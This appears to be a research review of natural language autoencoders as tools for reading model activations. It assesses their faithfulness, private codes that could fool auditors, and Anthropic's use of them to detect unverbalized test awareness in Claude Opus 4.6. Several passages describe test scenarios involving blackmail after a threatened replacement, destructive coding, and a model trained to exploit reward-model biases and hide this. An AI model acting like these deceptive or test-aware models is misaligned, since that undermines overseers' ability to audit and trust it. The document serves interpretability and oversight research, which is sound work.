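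Of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. These figures are lower bounds, because in a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that careless editing can distort the result. One language model often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which made about seven times as many claims seem grounded.

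The score does depend heavily on the explanation's general content. Dingeto altered whole explanations in several ways and measured how much of the score remained:

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

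Reconstruction evidently depends on the content words, but usually not on any single specific fact. One reason may be that the activation contains few such facts. Simple classifiers recovered specific facts from it only about 6% of the time after correction for guessing, compared with 18% for the general topic. A verbalizer that names a person or a date may therefore be adding a detail that the activation doesn't contain.

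Someone who wanted to deceive an auditor could exploit this insensitivity. In a test on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction. The penalty was about 87% smaller than for a random false word.

### Codes that only the partner can read

The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. To study this, Dingeto trained small models on stories made from a template, so that every fact was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she juggles later, after the point where the activation was taken. According to the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror and would go on to paint. This explanation scored 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score, so the reconstructor was using all three false words.

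Dingeto calls such words private codes. "Mirror" can help the reconstructor rebuild the activation if the verbalizer uses the word consistently, just as two card players can agree that a cough means a good hand. "Paint" can't be a mistaken reading of Mia's later activity, because the model hadn't reached that part of the story.

To test this interpretation, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. Between 53% and 89% of the coded claims had affected the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% affected the new one. True claims still affected the new reconstructor, so it wasn't simply worse at its task. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

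These results show that ordinary reconstruction training can produce an explanation that is false, fluent and essential to a high score. They come from tiny models with template sentences, and they don't show that Anthropic's NLAs use codes. The paraphrasing tests suggest that the released Qwen NLA mostly doesn't. An independent reconstructor would be a useful routine control, as shuffled labels are for features.

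Dingeto tried to fix the verbalizer by rewarding it for grounded claims. The reward went up because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, but the separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. He had more success changing how the target model is trained. His method, RECAP, adds simple classifiers during that training so that chosen facts stay easy to read from the model's activations. In the story models, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, about 45% of the words that the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. With 64 chosen words, any harm to text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero, but the benefit covers only those words and fades within a few hundred steps of further training if the classifiers are removed. RECAP also can't help explain an existing model.

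### Better reconstruction, more false claims

An independent robustness study, which Denamganaï summarises, tested how much the supervised start matters. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that one started from deliberately implausible summaries. The final FVE was 0.70 for the normal NLA and 0.68 for the other. Reconstruction training lowered the share of claims that a language model judged plausible from 21% to 7.6% for the normal NLA, and raised it from 0.08% to 0.7% for the other.

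Two NLAs with almost the same FVE differed tenfold in how often their claims were plausible, which is probably the clearest evidence that the FVE doesn't measure accuracy. The result also shows how much the content of the explanations depends on the summaries they started from. The exact percentages depend on one small model and a single judge, whose reliability the researchers didn't test.

Lek and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy on a larger scale. They repeated Anthropic's training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and had a language model separately judge how well a reader can answer questions from the explanation, whether the source text supports its claims, and how well it is written. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE during training in all three models, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

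Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat for their Claude models. Part of the difference may come from the index, because Anthropic also saw writing quality decline. But unsupported claims, measured separately, also rose by up to 11 percentage points. The target models and judges also differ, so it isn't clear whether larger models avoid the problem. Neither result fits the hope that training on reconstruction will gradually remove false claims.

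In the explanations from Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Readers could still use these explanations to answer 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly and to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. In one source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contains the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can still learn from them that someone's real name has just appeared in the passage or is about to.

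The share of unsupported claims is also biased, because the judge is given only the source text. It would count an accurate claim about the target model's plans as unsupported if the text didn't mention them.

### Two changes to the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the squared distance. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit an explanation, the best possible reconstructor has an expected squared distance of

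2 − 2‖μ‖

so the explanation can affect the reward only through this average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the explanation says that it is horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, as all four directions did before, so the expected distance is still 2 and the verbalizer earns nothing for being informative.

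Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise with the help of the explanation. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can infer from the explanation "horizontal" that the original pointed right. The verbalizer is rewarded for how well the noise can be removed, summed over many noise levels. The table compares Flow-NLA with standard training. The first two columns of figures show, as percentages, classification accuracy and the macro-F1 score for predicting whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

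| Model and training | Classification | Model's behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen, Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma, standard | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma, Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus, standard | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus, Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

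False or unsupported claims became less common in all three models, but predictions of behaviour became somewhat worse for two of them. Most claims still lacked support. The mathematical argument gives a reason for the new reward to capture more information, but not for the text to be more accurate, because training never compares the text with the source. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between their runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

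Bazzani and Mossing took the more direct route of rewarding accuracy. After 500 rounds of reconstruction training, they continued for 50 more with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. The judge read the passage and four sampled continuations and gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward became

−‖h − ĥ‖² + β(s − 5)/4

with β set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The main cost was that the NLA less often reported concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. Such concepts are in the activation but not in the text, so a verbalizer that has learned to agree with the text may become less willing to mention them.

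A worse side effect of using the judge throughout training was that the NLA learned to avoid errors by being vague, as some activation oracles do, although the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements. For a passage announcing a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA invented a student organisation at UC Berkeley and a club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge from the start wrote of an academic event, "likely university setting". When the judge was used for only 50 rounds, vagueness rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the researchers' scale.

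The judge also has instructions not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. The reward therefore improves the accuracy of claims that an auditor could already check against the transcript. It is unknown whether claims about the model's reasoning also become more accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer reconstruction training can make an NLA less useful. Its results improved on all of their tests during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLA got worse at revealing how the target model solved mathematical problems and at identifying the period of a book. They suggest that further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps more with rebuilding the activation.

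### Sufficient for rebuilding, but faithful?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn the objection into a general argument about what reconstruction can establish. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation is faithful if the role it gives an activation is the role the activation really plays in producing the output.
2. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
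3. A text can be sufficient to rebuild an activation closely without describing its role correctly.
4. So a high score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

In their example, an explanation says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about vocabulary. If so, replacing the part about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording happened to move the reconstructed vector.

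The definition of faithfulness is unnecessarily narrow. Many NLA claims, such as "this text concerns Korean historical records", describe only what an activation contains, not its role. Such a claim can be true of the target model's internals, and the score provides some support for claims about broad themes, since masking the content words destroys the score. The argument is strongest for claims about purposes and beliefs.

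By definition, the score depends only on how close the reconstruction is to the original. There is also good evidence that a text can be sufficient for reconstruction and still be wrong. Dingeto's story models produced false words that the reconstructor relied on, and changing a claim in Denamganaï's accounts barely lowered the score. But both experiments concerned facts about a text. Nobody has run the same tests on claims about an activation's role, because that would require knowing the role in advance.

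The conclusion follows if "show" means "prove". But a high score can still be evidence, because an imperfect test can be informative. Anthropic's deletion experiment suggests that this one is, at least slightly, since true claims helped reconstruction more than false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score was responding to closeness, not truth. They argue that if it measured truth, all false claims should help equally, but related false claims helped more than unrelated ones. This reply is not convincing if truth comes in degrees. A claim that names the wrong Korean king is still partly true, because the text is about Korean history. Šekrst and Geld also accept that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

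The best reply to the whole argument comes from Anthropic's editing experiments. Anthropic changed words in an explanation and added the resulting difference between the reconstructed vectors to the target model's activation, and the model's output changed in the expected direction. If replacing "reward" with "penalty" makes the model behave as though a penalty were coming, the vectors the reconstructor produces from these words must roughly match their ordinary meanings. A false description should then produce the wrong vector and a lower score.

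Šekrst and Geld answer that the edit shows only that the new word leads to a different region of the activation space, and that the change in the model's behaviour, not the score, tested the description. They are right that the score didn't test the description, but the edit does show that descriptive words can affect reconstruction. The effect of a single claim can be small, though. Anthropic's edits changed every mention of the relevant idea, whereas one false claim in Denamganaï's experiment added only 0.06 degrees to an error of 22 degrees. The score may therefore expose an explanation that is wrong throughout but miss a false sentence about the model's motives in one that is mostly adequate.

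Another reply is that explanations trained on this score convey information that ordinary prompting misses. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. This goes beyond the usual text-only baseline and is some evidence of privileged information. This evidence is limited because the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, and because the NLA had learned to write from summaries by another Claude model, which may have taught it some of these inferences. The test also shows that the explanations are informative, which Šekrst and Geld don't dispute, but not whether they describe an activation's role correctly.

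Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a high FVE as proof that an explanation is true, and they advise readers to look for recurring themes and check any hypothesis with another method. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest for hidden beliefs and goals, which are what auditors most want the tool for. They propose separating the details that identify an activation from those that supposedly explain it, and labeling the explanation a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervening on the model. They would also publish the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's thinking. Treating that rate as a minimum requires evidence that nobody has yet, because claims about a model's plans could be more or less accurate than claims about its input.

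## How Anthropic tested claims about Claude Opus 4.6 without the reconstruction score

Developers test new models in invented situations, and the results are hard to interpret if a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the NLA method, claims that Claude Opus 4.6 often suspects it is being tested without saying so. It bases this claim on explanations of the model's activations that mention a test when the model's written output doesn't. A high reconstruction score can't establish that these explanations are true, so the claim needs evidence from other experiments.

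### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But an explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

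In a test for destructive actions while coding, Anthropic reports signs in 16% of cases that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, though the model never mentioned this. The rate was 26% on problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured 16 evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten, and on seven of those the written output never mentioned a test.

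Asking the model afterwards is a simpler method that also provides evidence. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a model that is asked later may lie or combine clues it hadn't combined while answering.

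### One flag in 50

The published rates are the share of transcripts, not explanations, that count as evaluation-aware. For each transcript, the researchers pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and use the NLA to explain the activation at each one. A language model grades every explanation, and the transcript counts as evaluation-aware if at least one is flagged.

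This rule turns a small rate per explanation into a large rate per transcript. If the grader flags a share q of explanations, and the flags are independent, the share of transcripts with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

A false-flag rate of 1% per explanation would therefore mark 39% of transcripts as aware. Applying the formula in reverse gives the rate per explanation that would produce each published figure:

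| Transcripts | Share counted as aware | Implied share of explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 0.60% |
| Destructive coding test | 16% | 0.35% |
| Claude Code, internal use | 4% | 0.08% |
| claude.ai, real use | under 1% | under 0.02% |

Flags probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it shows that 26% is compatible with about one explanation in 170 mentioning a test, so the figure doesn't mean that the model suspects a test for a quarter of the time it spends on the benchmark.

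The 4% figure for Claude Code comes from two flagged transcripts out of 50. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have described the topic correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The SWE-bench result is clearly above this range, but an evaluation with a rate of 6% or 7% may not differ from ordinary use.

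Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of harmless explanations everywhere, it would mark 78% of harmless transcripts as aware. The rate on claude.ai is too low for that, so most of the disagreements probably involved borderline wording.

Agreement about an explanation's wording doesn't show that the explanation is true, or that the wording describes a suspicion of being tested. The grader is supposed to flag direct references to a benchmark or test, but not descriptions of a task's format or subject. One published example of awareness is "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format of a SWE-bench problem, which it has probably seen in its training data, without concluding that it is being tested now.

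The rule can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than it appeared in the written output. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss a short passage. If ten tokens out of 4,000 revealed a suspicion, the sample would include at least one of them only 12% of the time. A larger sample might not be enough, because even tokens right next to the model's written suspicion had explanations that didn't express it.

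### Changing how much the model should suspect

Nobody can observe what Opus 4.6 believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

Anthropic first compared the 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use. Some were ordinary conversations and Claude Code sessions. Others had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, and these can resemble safety tests. Rates were low on all of these controls.

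Anthropic also steered the model by taking its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested, subtracting those on a matching ordinary prompt, and adding or subtracting the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations tried, adding the difference raised the model's measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting it lowered that awareness. The six included two knowledge benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model never mentioned a test. In older transcripts from six of nine safety evaluations, measured awareness was almost zero before steering. On the other three, it fell steadily as the steering away from testing got stronger.

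Finally, Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a formal multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a casual request from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results support the measure as an indicator, because a measure unrelated to the model's state would not be expected to move in the predicted direction each time. They don't show that individual sentences in the explanations are true. Suppose an explanation says that the text comes from a benchmark, that the model suspects a test, and that it is being careful as a result. All three claims could become more common on evaluations even if only the one about the benchmark were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say only that the measure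 and the model's belief are "directionally related", and they recommend using it for comparisons.

### Does the NLA report suspicion or format?

Šekrst and Geld object that the experiments show only that something in the activations differs between evaluation and real use. It might be a belief about being tested, a representation of benchmark formatting, or a representation of how artificial the prompt seems.

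Research on linear probes shows that this worry is realistic. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. She had a language model rewrite real requests as benchmark questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark's structure, had almost no effect. When she retrained the probe on data where format didn't predict the answer, the error rate fell to 7.2%. The retrained probe may have learned to recognise the datasets, because its training and test examples came from the same four sources.

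Anthropic's realism edits have the same weakness as the original probe, because they change a prompt's format along with its realism. But Devbunova's control wouldn't resolve this problem for NLAs. A model that receives a real request written as an exam question has good reason to suspect a test, so an NLA that flags suspicion there could be correctly reporting what the model mistakenly believes.

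A more informative experiment would keep the exam question but give the model a reason not to suspect a test. Donnelly and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained to put a "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. It did so on 99.7% of MMLU questions, but on only 0.1% of the same questions when they told it in its instructions that this wasn't an evaluation, so the mark doesn't depend on format alone. Running an NLA under both conditions would show whether its explanations also mention testing less often.

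The mark also gives each prompt a label that doesn't come from the explanation, which Anthropic lacked. Donnelly and colleagues used this label to test linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, a method that translates activations into likely words. The best version of each had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 over four datasets, and none was reliable. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs. Their label also has limits. The model learned to produce the mark through special training, and without an explicit statement about testing, it seems to respond mostly to exam-like questions.

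Steering leaves the evaluation prompts unchanged, so it counts against the idea that the verbalizer mentions evaluations only because it has recovered text that looks like a benchmark. But the researchers added information about testing to the activations, including at the layer that the NLA reads. The verbalizer could report this addition accurately and still, without steering, mistake a benchmark-like format for the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

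Another possibility is that the verbalizer picked up its habit of mentioning evaluation from the Claude-written summaries it was first trained on. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study of Qwen2.5-7B, tested whether such habits survive reconstruction training. The researchers had Claude end every summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reconstruction training removed it completely in fewer than 100 rounds. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, mentions fell to 0.6% of explanations within 200 rounds. Reconstruction training can thus remove a habit that doesn't help rebuild the activation. Mentions of evaluation may well survive, though, because they are associated with certain kinds of text and so help identify the activation.

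### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

A more direct way to test an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the second line had begun, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between them. At the line break only, they then replaced the activation h with

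h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. From a strength of 0.5, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but only about half of the attempts worked, and some produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited explanation contains the word "mouse", the vector might make that word more likely everywhere. The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token at the end of the formula and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, although the edit contained no instruction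 to choose an odd number.

The effect of the reward is fragile, since the share of even answers depends on small details of the prompt. The experiment apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the model may respond to the added vector as it would to being told in the prompt that even numbers carry a penalty. If so, the result doesn't show whether the original activation held a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer.

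Both edits also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. Suppose the model had no rhyme in mind and the verbalizer had guessed "rabbit" from the carrot in the first line. The difference between the reconstructions of the two texts would still point from rabbits towards mice, and adding it might still make the model write about a mouse. The best evidence that the model plans its rhymes is that earlier researchers found such planning in Claude Haiku 3.5 with another method. Neither edit changed an explanation's claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

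### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Spanish. In one case, a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka. The explanations described the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

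The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Unlike a reconstruction score, this check could have failed for reasons unrelated to the NLA, so it is some of the best evidence that the method is useful in practice.

It is weaker evidence that each explanation was accurate. An engineer who saw only the Russian replies might also have suspected mismatched translations, and the paper doesn't compare investigators who used the NLA with those who didn't. Anthropic says the examples caused the behaviour, while the paper says only that they corroborated the hypothesis. The verbalizer may also have learned the same fault, because Anthropic usually builds its NLAs from earlier versions of the model under study. In that case, "Russian" could have come partly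 from the verbalizer's weights.

The researchers checked another case with attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence an output. Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. The graph supported this account of where the number came from. It showed features for a number ending in 91 before the tool call, and these influenced the output more than the tool's result did. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers didn't take this as evidence of a plan to deceive.

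### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark measures success over many attempts. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions the target and succeeds if it discovers that the target has learned about the biases and exploits them.

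According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented study.

This is a substantial improvement, but agents with the NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA helped them connect a behaviour to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The grader may have slightly favoured agents with the NLA, because the researchers found that an earlier grader undervalued evidence from the model's internals and added a rule giving credit for it. They checked the new grader against their own judgements of 22 reports.

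*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, objects that the headline figure applies only when auditors have no training data. Agents that could search the pretraining text found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. The commentary overstates its case in saying that NLAs help only when the data are withheld. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs also helped agents with access to all of the training data. Those agents mostly searched data from the later training stages, apparently because they expected the hidden motive to come from there, but the Oxford study was in the pretraining text.

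The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle, where earlier research on the same target had found the relevant feature. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The benchmark doesn't rule out the explainer prior either. The researchers built the NLA from the target, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. When an explanation mentions "known reward model biases", the activation may have supplied that fact, or may only have prompted the verbalizer to recall it. An auditor who wants to uncover the secret can use the answer in either case. One could test which it was by feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer.

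### Successes and failures

The case studies of the couplet, the reward formula and the Russian replies show that the method can work, but not how often, because the researchers chose them and readers don't know how many other explanations weren't useful. This is less of a problem for the 16 evaluations and the auditing benchmark, because their published results include unfavourable ones.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) is one of two later studies that tested NLAs on many cases with known answers. A predictor had to say whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and the researchers made the edit to check. The predictor did no better with NLAs or the other activation tools than with the transcript alone. A judge found an explicit statement of cause and effect in the NLA's output for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The same kinds of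 tools had clearly helped in auditing games with narrowly trained models, so Anthropic's benchmark result may not carry over to ordinary questions about why a model behaved as it did.

Bazzani and Mossing tested one such question on Qwen3-8B. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had influenced its answer. A judge then tried to determine the same thing from the NLA's explanation. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of NLA training, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.
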